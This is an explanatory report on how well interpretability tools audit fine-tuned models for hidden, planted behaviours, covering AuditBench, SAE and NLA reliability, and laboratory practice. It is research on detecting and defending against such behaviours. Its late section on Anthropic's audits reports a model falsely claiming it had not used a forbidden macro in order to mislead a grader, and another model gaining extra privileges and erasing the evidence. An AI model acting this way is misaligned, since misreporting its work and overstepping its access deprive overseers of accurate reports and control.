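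The software is public, and a run is cheap. Over sixteen runs of 25,000 tokens each, the investigator generates 400,000 tokens, which costs $4 at $10 per million. Reading the target's answers would add to that, perhaps several times as much. Users of the helper-model tools don't need to know about latents or layers, but they do need to control the exact text the model receives. Anyone running open weights can do this, though many chat services don't allow it.

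### Two behaviours that chat alone missed

One model was trained to express scepticism about AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. On the version trained on documents and then by imitation, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using SAEs. The active latents included ones for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, so the agent began asking about AI policy and eventually noticed that the model was more critical of AI rules than of other rules.

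This is roughly how a released SAE is supposed to help a developer. The latents suggested a subject but did not reveal the behaviour, which the auditor then found by asking ordinary questions. However, activation oracles led to the answer in 14 of 16 runs, and prefilling and text completion with a helper model each did so in 15. The researchers had also tuned their tools on this model and eleven others, so all of these scores may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

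In the other case, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and no white-box tool helped. User sampling with a helper model exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on the document version and 14 on the transcript version. When asked to write the user's side of a conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

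### From a tool's output to the right answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without an agent, by checking whether its output contained good evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

Agents often failed to make good use of their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the target's response, they often chose an opening the target would probably have written anyway. A helper model fixes this by generating varied inputs automatically, which accounts for much of the gain in the results table.

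Noisy tool output also distracted agents from better ideas. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it, and half of them used those questions to pursue theories from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models under honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have. On the easiest type of model, the agent did 5 percentage points worse with Petri and 11 points worse with honesty steering.

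Even good evidence did not always lead the agents to the right hypothesis. For the model that writes code to pass specific tests, the SAE produced latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were very close to the planted behaviour, but the agents responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. Petri's summaries of conversations plainly described one model's escalating enthusiasm, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

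The researchers filtered the SAE output heavily before the agent saw it. They ran 50 generic prompts through each target and kept the 50 most active latents at every token. Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded latents whose labels concerned syntax or other low-level details, then scored each token on whether its remaining latents shared a theme. The agent saw only tokens that scored at least 0.4. A lower threshold left too much noise, and a higher one removed too many useful tokens.

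The researchers chose the 0.4 threshold by comparing results on the twelve development models, whose behaviours they knew. The company has no such models for Qwen3.5-9B. It could use the same threshold without knowing whether it suits a different SAE, or plant a few behaviours in copies of its own base model and tune the filter on those. Planting behaviours is affordable with LoRA, but it is a research project that a company without interpretability staff would probably not think to attempt. The filter also relies on labels for the latents, so bad labels would cause it to remove good evidence.

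### Natural behaviours and stronger investigators

Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually clear traces in a model's activations. If that distorts the results, it should favour white-box tools, yet they still performed worse. The objection applies less to the company's model than to a large laboratory's, because the company's training was also narrow.

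In other ways, planted behaviours may be harder to find than accidental ones, because models can be trained to deny them. Some models also show their planted behaviour only weakly. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) set a standard in advance for 13 of the Qwen3 14B models. Each had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen3 did. Only seven passed, so an auditor who misses a behaviour in one of the Qwen models may have missed it because the model barely shows it. The Llama models in the main experiments all showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

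*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) is a large test that used unexpected behaviours nobody had planted, such as a coding error Gemma made because of misleading parameter names. The researchers changed the prompt, sampled the model again and measured whether the behaviour became more or less common. Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict the effect of each change from the original transcript. In some settings it could also query an SAE, an NLA or an activation oracle up to five times.

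None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, even after several attempts to get the predictor to use the tools better. The tools' output usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours they tested were simple. The test also involves explaining a behaviour that has already been noticed, whereas the company first has to notice it.

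The other main objection to AuditBench is that its investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model, and a better one might make better use of the SAE's latents. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between how useful a tool is and how well agents do with it to narrow as agents improve. No one appears to have published a rerun of their comparison with a stronger investigator. The closest evidence is mixed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited from NLAs but not from SAEs in the reward-model game, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing from either on natural behaviours.

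A stronger investigator might also need the internals less. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B essays, blog posts and old books and asked it for the writer's native language, the writer's age or the period. It usually answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text, so the NLA was extracting information in the activations that the model couldn't report. Given only the text, Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B had. Similarly, a company that audits a nine-billion-parameter model with one of the best commercial models may find that the investigator can infer from the model's answers most of what it would have learned from a text explainer.

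### Introspection adapters

A newer method uses an introspection adapter, a LoRA trained to make a fine-tuned model describe its own behaviour when prompted. Shenoy and colleagues fine-tuned several hundred copies of one model, each with a known behaviour, and trained a single adapter on all of them. A developer can add the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy of the same model and ask whether the model does anything unusual.

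On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. This lead is uncertain because Sheshadri and colleagues later found a fault in the data for their KTO models, retrained them and reran every experiment. Their best black-box tool now succeeds 58.0% of the time.

The adapter has two drawbacks for a small developer. Someone has to train hundreds of copies for each base model, and Shenoy and colleagues did this mostly for Llama 3.3 70B, with some experiments on Qwen3. The adapter also tends to report behaviours from its own training when the model has none of them, so a developer checking a model with nothing wrong could get a false alarm.

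Model size also matters. On Qwen3 14B, which is closer in size to the company's model, direct questions brought out the planted AuditBench behaviour only about 10% of the time. *WaXup* (2026) raises the rate on the same models by also training the adapter on blends of the known copies, though the ordinary adapter it starts from had barely helped on one group of AuditBench models.

### The argument for white-box access

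Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on black-box access for audits. An auditor can try only a limited number of prompts, the choice of prompts can bias the result, and a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor who has the weights can search for failures using gradients, fine-tune the model to reveal dormant abilities, and inspect its activations.

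AuditBench's white-box tools read or steer activations. None used gradients to search for a prompt that triggers the behaviour, so the benchmark is evidence only about the value of access to activations. Introspection adapters also need the weights, but the auditor doesn't have to read activations. Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, such as training data and documentation. The reward-model game supports this request, since most of the early wins depended on finding the right documents.

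The *AuditBench* results are disappointing for tools that inspect activations. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader noted that the researchers had trained the models specifically to resist black-box questioning, which should have favoured white-box tools, and called the outcome a "meaningful negative update" on this use of interpretability. Another agreed, but thought it counted mainly against current methods, because researchers have explored only a small part of what white-box access allows.

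The model that flatters Anthropic researchers is the hardest case for Casper and colleagues' argument. They expect black-box testing to miss rare failures like this one, where the model behaves normally until a user mentions working at Anthropic. But a black-box tool found the behaviour, and the white-box tools did not. The black-box tool worked because the model could produce its own trigger when asked to write as a user. The tool might miss a trigger that the model never writes, such as an arbitrary string of characters.

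## Tests of whether the tools' output can be trusted

The personnel-software company, unlike the organisers of an auditing game, does not know what its audit should find. Suppose it runs an SAE on its model and a latent labelled "unfair treatment at work" comes near the top of the list. The label will look convincing to anyone who knows the training data, whether or not it is correct. A specialist would check which passages the label came from, whether the latent is just as active in the base model, and whether a simpler method finds the same thing, but a personnel manager would probably not think to do so. Since early 2025, several groups of researchers have run checks like these on SAEs, their labels and text explainers, and much of what they found is discouraging.

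### SAEs compared with simple probes

A linear probe is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, using weights learned from labelled examples. If an SAE's latents match the concepts a model uses, a probe that reads a few latents should do at least as well as one that reads the raw activation, especially when examples are scarce or some labels are wrong.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and passed the last token's layer 20 activation through a Gemma Scope SAE. They then trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and compared it with five ordinary methods trained on the raw activation.

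The researchers imitated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data and then uses it on new data. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average result. SAE probes also gave no average benefit when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabeled, and they often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test text differed from the training text. In a direct comparison, SAE probes won on 2.2% of the datasets.

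An earlier test by Anthropic slightly favoured SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that much of the apparent advantage came from comparing them with a weak ordinary probe. When they let the SAE probe use each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, its win rate rose to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probe a good way to use information from the whole prompt, the SAE probe's win rate fell to 8.7%.

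In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to auditing. They tested ways to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, while a single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. About 20 latents could fit them, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

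They also trained an ordinary probe on the SAE's reconstructed activations, and it too did significantly worse on the new jailbreaks. The SAE had therefore discarded information about harmful intent, even though it was built for that family of models. The company's SAE could discard information about blame in the same way.

### What a random control shows

A tool's score means little unless we know what a tool that had learned nothing would score. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., February 2026) measured this by training SAEs with one part fixed at random values. In one version, each latent's direction was fixed at a random vector, so the SAE could learn only when to activate each latent.

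One test used the single best latent in each SAE to classify text by properties such as sentiment, news topic and programming language. With 225 latents active per token, the SAE with random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one, while guessing would score 0.50. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, and with that many, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. The company's first step ranks latents by how well they separate workplace prompts from other prompts, so a latent can come top of that ranking without corresponding to any concept the model uses.

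Trained SAEs did better than SAEs with random directions on other measures. With 160 latents active, one trained SAE explained 85% of the variance in activations, compared with 58% for its random-direction counterpart. On a test of changing one fact without disturbing others, trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 and random-direction SAEs scored 0.57 to 0.62.

Some of the closest results come from a looser control, in which directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Under this control, labels predicted a latent's activity with 88% accuracy, against 90% for a fully trained SAE. But a cosine of 0.8 lets training supply up to 36% of a direction's squared length. Random vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so that leaves plenty of room to learn. The small gap in accuracy is therefore weaker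 evidence against SAEs than it appears. Korznikov and colleagues criticize the measures but do not reject SAEs.

Their other experiment is more worrying for an auditor. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth, the TopK design that Qwen-Scope uses, recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common features, so a company searching for a rare trigger has reason to doubt that its SAE has a feature for it.

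### Unreliable benchmarks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests, whose scores a developer might use to choose between released SAEs. He ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, and calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real.

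| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Removing an unwanted association (top 10 latents) | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Affecting one concept without others (top 50 latents) | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last two tests had a worse fault. In versions that switched off 500 latents, scores fell as the SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs. The pruning experiments by Gupte, Zhang and Khalili used the same two kinds of measure to score bias removal and selectivity, so the damage those scores appeared to show is less certain.

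He also trained four similar SAEs from three random seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the four designs, and four of those seven measured only reconstruction. On several of the other measures, a different design scored best with each seed. It isn't worth the company's time to compare benchmark scores when choosing between Qwen-Scope's two sparsity levels.

### Using SAEs to discover unknown concepts

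Defenders of SAEs reply that probing is the wrong test. Training a probe requires knowing what to look for and having labelled examples of it, and an auditor often has neither. Lamsiyah and colleagues accept that a reusable set of latents can help with exploration even if it is no better at a fixed prediction task.

Both negative studies contain evidence for this reply. Smith and colleagues' SAE probes helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended with brackets. An ordinary probe could have learned to detect the brackets instead of the harm. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences, and used it on a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. Where the latent disagreed with a label, the label was often wrong. By a majority vote of three language models, 25% of the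 labels were wrong. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe, presumably because it had never learned from the wrong labels.

However, Kantamneni and colleagues later found that an ordinary probe could expose the same problem if someone looked at the sentences where it disagreed with the labels. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the formatting differences without SAEs, given more time. The SAE's advantage was that its latents and example passages already existed and pointed to something nobody had thought to check.

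That advantage could be real for the company. OpenAI's "toxic persona" latent shows what an SAE can reveal, but SAEs gave little benefit on the AuditBench models, where the agent had no prompts known to bring out the misbehaviour. The defence is reasonable, but it supports using an SAE to suggest questions, not treating a list of latents as an answer.

### How automatic labels fail

A language model usually labels a latent from the passages that activate it most, which are an extreme sample. The latent may respond strongly to one thing and weakly, but far more often, to others. Smith and colleagues note that weak activations often don't seem to fit an interpretation at all. A label based only on the strongest examples can therefore be correct for those examples but wrong for most of the text on which the latent is active.

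In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, a single latent distinguished Italian subjects from others with an AUC of 0.989, meaning that it ranked a random Italian subject above a random non-Italian one 98.9% of the time. The latent was almost certainly related to Italy, but GPT-4o had labelled it "names of researchers and scientific authors", so someone searching the labels for "Italy" would not have found it. GPT-4o possibly chose that label because the passages that activated the latent most strongly were reference lists full of Italian surnames.

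A label can also be too broad. Another latent, labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms, picked out the phrase in English text with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not respond to the French phrase at all. If every example is in English, neither the labelling model nor a person reading the examples can tell that the latent misses the phrase in another language. A company with customers in several countries could use a latent to check for bias on English questions and miss the same bias on French ones.

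Using a second language model to grade the labels helps, but the two models may share blind spots. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe this as a self-referential loop in *DECODE*, and they built software that adds human review. Several language models label each latent independently, several tests score the labels, and a person reviews the cases that matter most. The software separates faults in the label, such as missing a shared word ending or topic, from faults in the SAE, such as a latent with no coherent pattern or two latents that divide one concept arbitrarily. Better labelling can correct only the faults in the label. Agreement between labelling models is a useful sign, although Kim and colleagues warn that it may also reflect shared biases.

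A label that predicts activity well may still describe something that only occurs alongside the true cause. Šekrst and Geld point out that such a label can fail when the data change. Fine-tuning on workplace questions changes the data, so the public labels for Qwen3.5-9B-Base need retesting on the company's own text.

### False claims in NLA descriptions

In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested whether the individual claims in an NLA's descriptions matter to the reconstruction. He took the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, changed one claim at a time to a false alternative, and measured

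grounding of a claim = reconstruction score of the description − score with that claim changed

The unchanged descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% made a noticeable difference when changed. Rewording the descriptions did little harm to the reconstruction, but masking their content words ruined it. The NLA's reconstruction evidently relied on the general subject of the text and not on most of the names, dates and details in the descriptions.

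Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound. In a control, a related test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed grounded claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7%. An ungrounded claim may still be true, but if it is false, training creates no pressure to correct it.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split each NLA description into separate claims and check them against the source text. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the Qwen NLA's description gave three other names. The table shows the share of claims that the source contradicted or did not support. The second column is for NLAs the researchers trained with the standard method, and the third is for Flow-NLA, their proposed remedy.

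| Model | Released NLA | Standard method, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4% | – | – |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The released NLAs' descriptions were still informative. A language model that read only these descriptions answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the text correctly and picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time. The table's figures also somewhat understate the NLAs' accuracy, because a correct claim about something the model thought but never wrote would count as unsupported. Auditors most want claims of this kind but can't check them against the text.

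### Why a good reconstruction doesn't prove a description true

Suppose an NLA swapped "employer" and "employee" in every description, and its reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The reconstructions would be exactly as good as before, and every description of a dispute would mislead the personnel manager. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves the general case. If σ is any consistent rewording that the reconstructor can undo, then

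(reconstructor ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ verbalizer) = reconstructor ∘ verbalizer

The symbol ∘ means the operation on the right happens first. The two sides are equal, so no reconstruction score can detect the rewording. In practice, the warm start and the penalty for drifting from it keep NLAs close to ordinary English, and Denamganaï did not find that private codes explained the failures he measured. But Dingeto found such codes in all five standard runs of a toy system whose true contents he knew, and the reconstructor there relied on false wording.

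Denamganaï then tested whether descriptions help a reader tell truth from falsehood. For 96 conversations with Qwen2.5-7B and 93 with Gemma 3 12B, a language model wrote a short true account and several fluent false versions with one or two details changed. A judge had to pick out the true account. Scores ran from 0%, meaning the judge did no better than with evidence from an unrelated conversation, to 100%, meaning it ranked every account correctly. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma when given the NLA's description, and 92% to 100% when given the conversation itself. It scored 19% when given an activation oracle's answer instead of the NLA's description.

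Descriptions were much better for identifying which conversation an activation came from. In October 2026, Šekrst and Geld used the same distinction to argue on philosophical grounds that an NLA can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Their example is Anthropic's evidence that a model believed it was being tested. Making the prompts more realistic changed the NLA's descriptions as expected, but the descriptions would also change if the activation merely represented artificial wording or the format of a benchmark. In the company's case, the NLA might describe an activation as "assumes the employer is at fault" when it only represents a letter of complaint.

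They prefer intervention, as in the Dallas example, because it does not depend on the description sounding right. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an intervention that changed a model's answer through a route the model had not used before, so even a successful intervention may not show how the model normally works.

### Longer training and other remedies

An NLA's descriptions can become less useful to an auditor even as its reconstruction improves. As Lek and colleagues trained their standard NLAs, the descriptions became more informative but also contained more unsupported claims and writing faults. In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing reported that some auditing scores rose early in training and then fell, while reconstruction kept improving. Their NLA became worse at revealing how Qwen3-8B had solved a mathematics problem and when a book was written. They suggest that training may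 replace details useful to an auditor with details more useful for rebuilding the activation. A developer who trains an NLA should therefore save and test early versions as well as the final one.

The researchers also tried rewarding accuracy by having Claude Opus 4.8 check the claims in each description and raise or lower the reward accordingly. When they did this throughout training, the NLA made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For example, a description of a Korean-language event at a university became "academic event or presentation announcement". Using the reward for only the last 50 rounds of training substantially improved accuracy with little extra vagueness, though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts the researchers had injected into the model.

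Flow-NLA changes the reconstruction task by giving the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description. The reconstructor must remove the noise, at many noise levels. This rewards descriptions that rule out wrong activations, even if they don't improve a single best guess. In Lek and colleagues' own runs, the method kept most descriptions as useful as before. It reduced the share of unsupported claims by 8 to 17 percentage points compared with the standard method, but at least six in ten claims were still unsupported.

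*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) presents AVPO, a method that turns an activation back into an approximation of the original text. The user can read this text, and a separate model answers questions from it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best version scored 17.1 points higher than the strongest competitor on questions about general meaning and 9.3 points higher on questions about details, but it reached only about 62% on both. More than a third of its texts consisted largely of repeated phrases. The comparison did not include NLAs.

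Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, trains the model under study so that chosen facts stay easy for a probe to read. In a test on a 160-million-parameter model, a probe could then distinguish an NLA's true claims from false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without RECAP. The company could add RECAP to its fine-tuning, but it would have to choose the facts in advance, so the method would not help with a side effect nobody expected.

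### Checks a developer can run

The company can use these tools sensibly without repairing them. It can treat each latent or description as a hypothesis and test it with four checks that require no knowledge of interpretability.

The first test is a plain prompting baseline, best run before anyone looks at the tool's output. The company has a language model compare the two models' answers, as Kempf and colleagues did, and also asks the copy directly about any unusual tendencies. If this finds the same problem as the SAE, the company can investigate it without having to interpret the latent. Denamganaï's results suggest that for anything visible in the text, reading the text works far better than reading an NLA's account of it.

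As a control, the company should run every tool on the base model as well as the copy, because fine-tuning cannot have caused a finding that appears equally in both. To check a ranking of latents by how much they changed, it can repeat the ranking 100 times, each time swapping the base model's and the copy's activations for a random selection of about half the prompts. A latent deserves attention if its real change is larger than the largest change in at least 95 of those shuffled rankings. To check an NLA, the company can give a reader descriptions from unrelated prompts. If the reader still concludes that the model sides with employees, the conclusion came from the reader's expectations.

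To check a label, an engineer collects 20 passages that weren't used to write it, ten that activate the latent at various strengths and ten that don't. The passages should include the company's own material in every language its customers use, and the inactive ones should include near misses, such as a dispute where the text sides with the employer. A colleague who sees the label but not the activations guesses which passages activate the latent. Random guessing gets 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a fair pass mark. If an audit tests 20 worthless labels, though, at least one will still pass by luck about a third of the time.

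The most important check is to test the behaviour directly. If a latent suggests that the model favours employees, the company can write 100 questions about disputes in which either side might be right, and compare how often each model sides with the employee. The base model only continues text, so its prompt needs a few sample questions and answers. With 100 questions per model, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be due to chance. An engineer can also subtract the latent's direction from the copy's activations, then separately subtract random directions of equal length. The suspicion gains support if only subtracting the latent's direction reduces the slant. The engineer should leave the rest of each activation alone, because replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction would mix the latent's effect with that of the SAE's errors.

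The estimates below assume 20 latents, three suspicions that reach the last check, 30 seconds to judge a passage and a minute to review each question or answer.

| Check | Computing and model fees | Staff time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting baseline | About $13 | 3 hours |
| Base-model and shuffled controls | Under $1 | 3 hours |
| Held-out passages for 20 labels | Under $1 | 6 hours |
| Behaviour tests for three suspicions | Under $1 | 9 hours |

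The work takes about 21 hours in total, or nearly three working days, and costs less than $20 apart from wages. An engineer writing the scripts for the first time might need twice as long. The optional test of subtracting directions would take perhaps another day.

These checks can expose a false finding, but they can't show what the tools missed. To test for misses, the company would have to fine-tune a copy of the model with a slant it chose and see whether its audit finds that slant.

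## How laboratories and small developers use the tools

The best-documented uses of these tools are at the organisations that build them. Their staff usually start from a fault they have already noticed, use the tool to find a possible cause, and then confirm it some other way. The personnel-software company would have no known fault to start from and no comparable staff.

### NLAs in Anthropic's audits

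Anthropic uses NLAs to examine new Claude models before release, which Bazzani and Mossing describe as common practice. The clearest case is an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on five such conversations, each with a different language. In one, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian before any plausible clue, such as the word "vodka", appeared in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In all five conversations, the descriptions named the language well before the model wrote in it, and almost never named another foreign language.

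The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer that someone had forgotten to translate, and they later found such examples in the training data. The company could search its data more easily than Anthropic, because someone can read its few hundred examples in a day. Thinking of the explanation would be harder for a personnel manager, who has probably never seen how translated training data goes wrong.

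Other cases concern motives, which are harder to confirm. During training, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro (a shortcut that stands for a longer piece of code) after being told not to, and added a line stating that it had used none. The NLA described the added line as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader or a trick. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of the same model that gained extra privileges on a computer system and then removed the evidence. The NLA described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

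Anthropic also uses NLAs to estimate how often a model's activations represent a conversation as a possible test. The researchers take 50 random tokens from the model's responses, describe the activation at each, and count the conversation if any description refers to a test. Anthropic's summary gives a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% on real conversations with Claude users.

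A language model graded the descriptions behind these percentages, and two of the researchers checked its work by grading 186 by hand, agreeing with it 97% of the time. Even so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the rates only to compare one set of conversations with another. In a test that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the model wrote down its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because the 50 tokens examined, out of several thousand, usually missed the relevant passage.

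Anthropic usually starts its NLAs from an early snapshot of a Claude model. The researchers report that these NLAs also seem to work on other versions of that model, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to reuse an existing NLA. However, the researchers say they did not study this carefully.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how neural networks work and towards research that could help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Lindsey writes that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only a model's text may miss more. The team also has more incidents to investigate, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and attempts to cover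 up forbidden actions.

Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. That is a useful standard for the company, since the developers of NLAs, who can check them against other methods, still don't rely on them alone.

Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. The effect of these changes on small developers is hard to predict. Practical tools may be easier to use than dictionaries of millions of latents, but Anthropic's monitors work on Claude, whose weights are closed, and neither laboratory has to publish versions for open models. Some releases have continued. In October 2026,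 *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) announced an improved Jacobian Lens, with free code and a hosted demonstration on an open Qwen model.

### Alibaba's uses of Qwen-Scope

Alibaba's Qwen Team used its SAEs to change models as well as to study them. Its most thorough example concerns answers that slip into the wrong language, the same fault that Anthropic traced with an NLA. The team found that the score of a latent for Chinese rose gradually over the tokens before a slip. As in the team's earlier example, subtracting the latent's direction made Chinese less likely, but subtracting the direction of an unrelated language had almost no effect.

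Doing this for every token in production would be awkward, so the team built the correction into fine-tuning. It added a term to the training loss:

loss = usual loss + λ × average of Σ max(0, f_s(x) − α_s)

Here f_s(x) is the score of language latent s before the SAE sets small values to zero, and α_s is that latent's usual score on text in the language of the example. The sum covers all latents for the unwanted language. The penalty applies only when one of them rises above its usual score, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

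The table gives the share of responses that contained any text in the unwanted language after training on 210,000 examples. The third column shows results for the better of two other remedies reported in *Qwen-Scope*.

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Best other remedy | With the SAE term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81% | 0.53% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
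| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36% | 0.06% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96% | 0.70% | 0.66% |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16% | 0.09% | 0.07% |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43% | 0.22% | 0.07% |

The method did best in every row of the table, but on the larger model, which is closer in size to the company's, it reduced slips into Chinese by only 31%, barely more than the next-best remedy. The team considers the model's general abilities intact, although its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about two points in a related experiment.

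The second example concerns models that get stuck repeating themselves. To find the latents involved, the team compared activations at the first and last occurrences of a repeated token. Penalising these latents directly would have been risky, because they were also active when the model had a good reason to repeat something, such as restating the options in a multiple-choice question. Instead, the team strengthened them when generating one answer in each group sampled during reinforcement learning. This steered the model towards repetition in that answer, so that training could discourage it.

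Repetition fell to a very low level in all three models tested, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only a little. Scores on a multilingual mathematics test rose by 2 to 6 points from before this training, and scores for following instructions fell by 1 to 2. The team had first tried steering models towards better answers, but steering couldn't produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent.

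A third experiment is closer to what a small developer might do, because it used LoRA on Qwen3-8B. The team looked for safety-related latents that its training examples rarely or never activated, then had GPT-4 write prompts to activate them. After training on 4,000 real safety examples and 4,000 of these synthetic ones, the model responded correctly to 77.75% of test prompts, where a correct response meant refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one. The figure was 71.75% with 8,000 real examples, and 72.00% with 4,000 real and 4,000 untargeted synthetic ones. The company could use the same method to look for kinds of workplace dispute missing from its questions and answers.

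In all of these cases, the Qwen Team knew what it wanted to change and could measure whether it had succeeded. It lists auditing, and comparing models before and after fine-tuning, among directions for future research. In a statement included with the release, the team also forbids using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research. A company that wants to suppress a latent in a commercial product would benefit from legal advice on how this restriction applies.

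### Signs of use by small developers

There are many modified open models that someone might want to audit. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues count more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. Individuals uploaded most of them, and some have millions of downloads. Harabor and colleagues ask how a user could tell whether the person who removed the refusals also added a backdoor.

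One experiment shows how a published method can fail. Researchers tried to switch off known backdoors in 16 models, none larger than eight billion parameters, by steering. One steering direction came from six questions that Anthropic had used to build a detector for such models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests could miss the damage that steering did to a model's written answers. Without the random directions as a control, a beginner might have mistaken some of the changes for success.

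Companies outside the field use interpretability with help from specialists. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists a talk on Goodfire's work that used Rakuten, the Japanese internet company, as an example. Rakuten's application detects personal data in several languages. Because it filters text rather than auditing a model, and Goodfire's specialists were involved, it is weak evidence about whether a company could audit its own model alone.

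The community projects that Lin and colleagues collected in April 2026 are mostly for research and learning. They include replications of published experiments, a tool for comparing two latents side by side, and an analysis of attribution graphs by a physical scientist who borrowed methods from biology. These projects show that newcomers can run the tools and produce work with them. None is an audit in which a company without interpretability staff examined its own fine-tuned model and reported the results.

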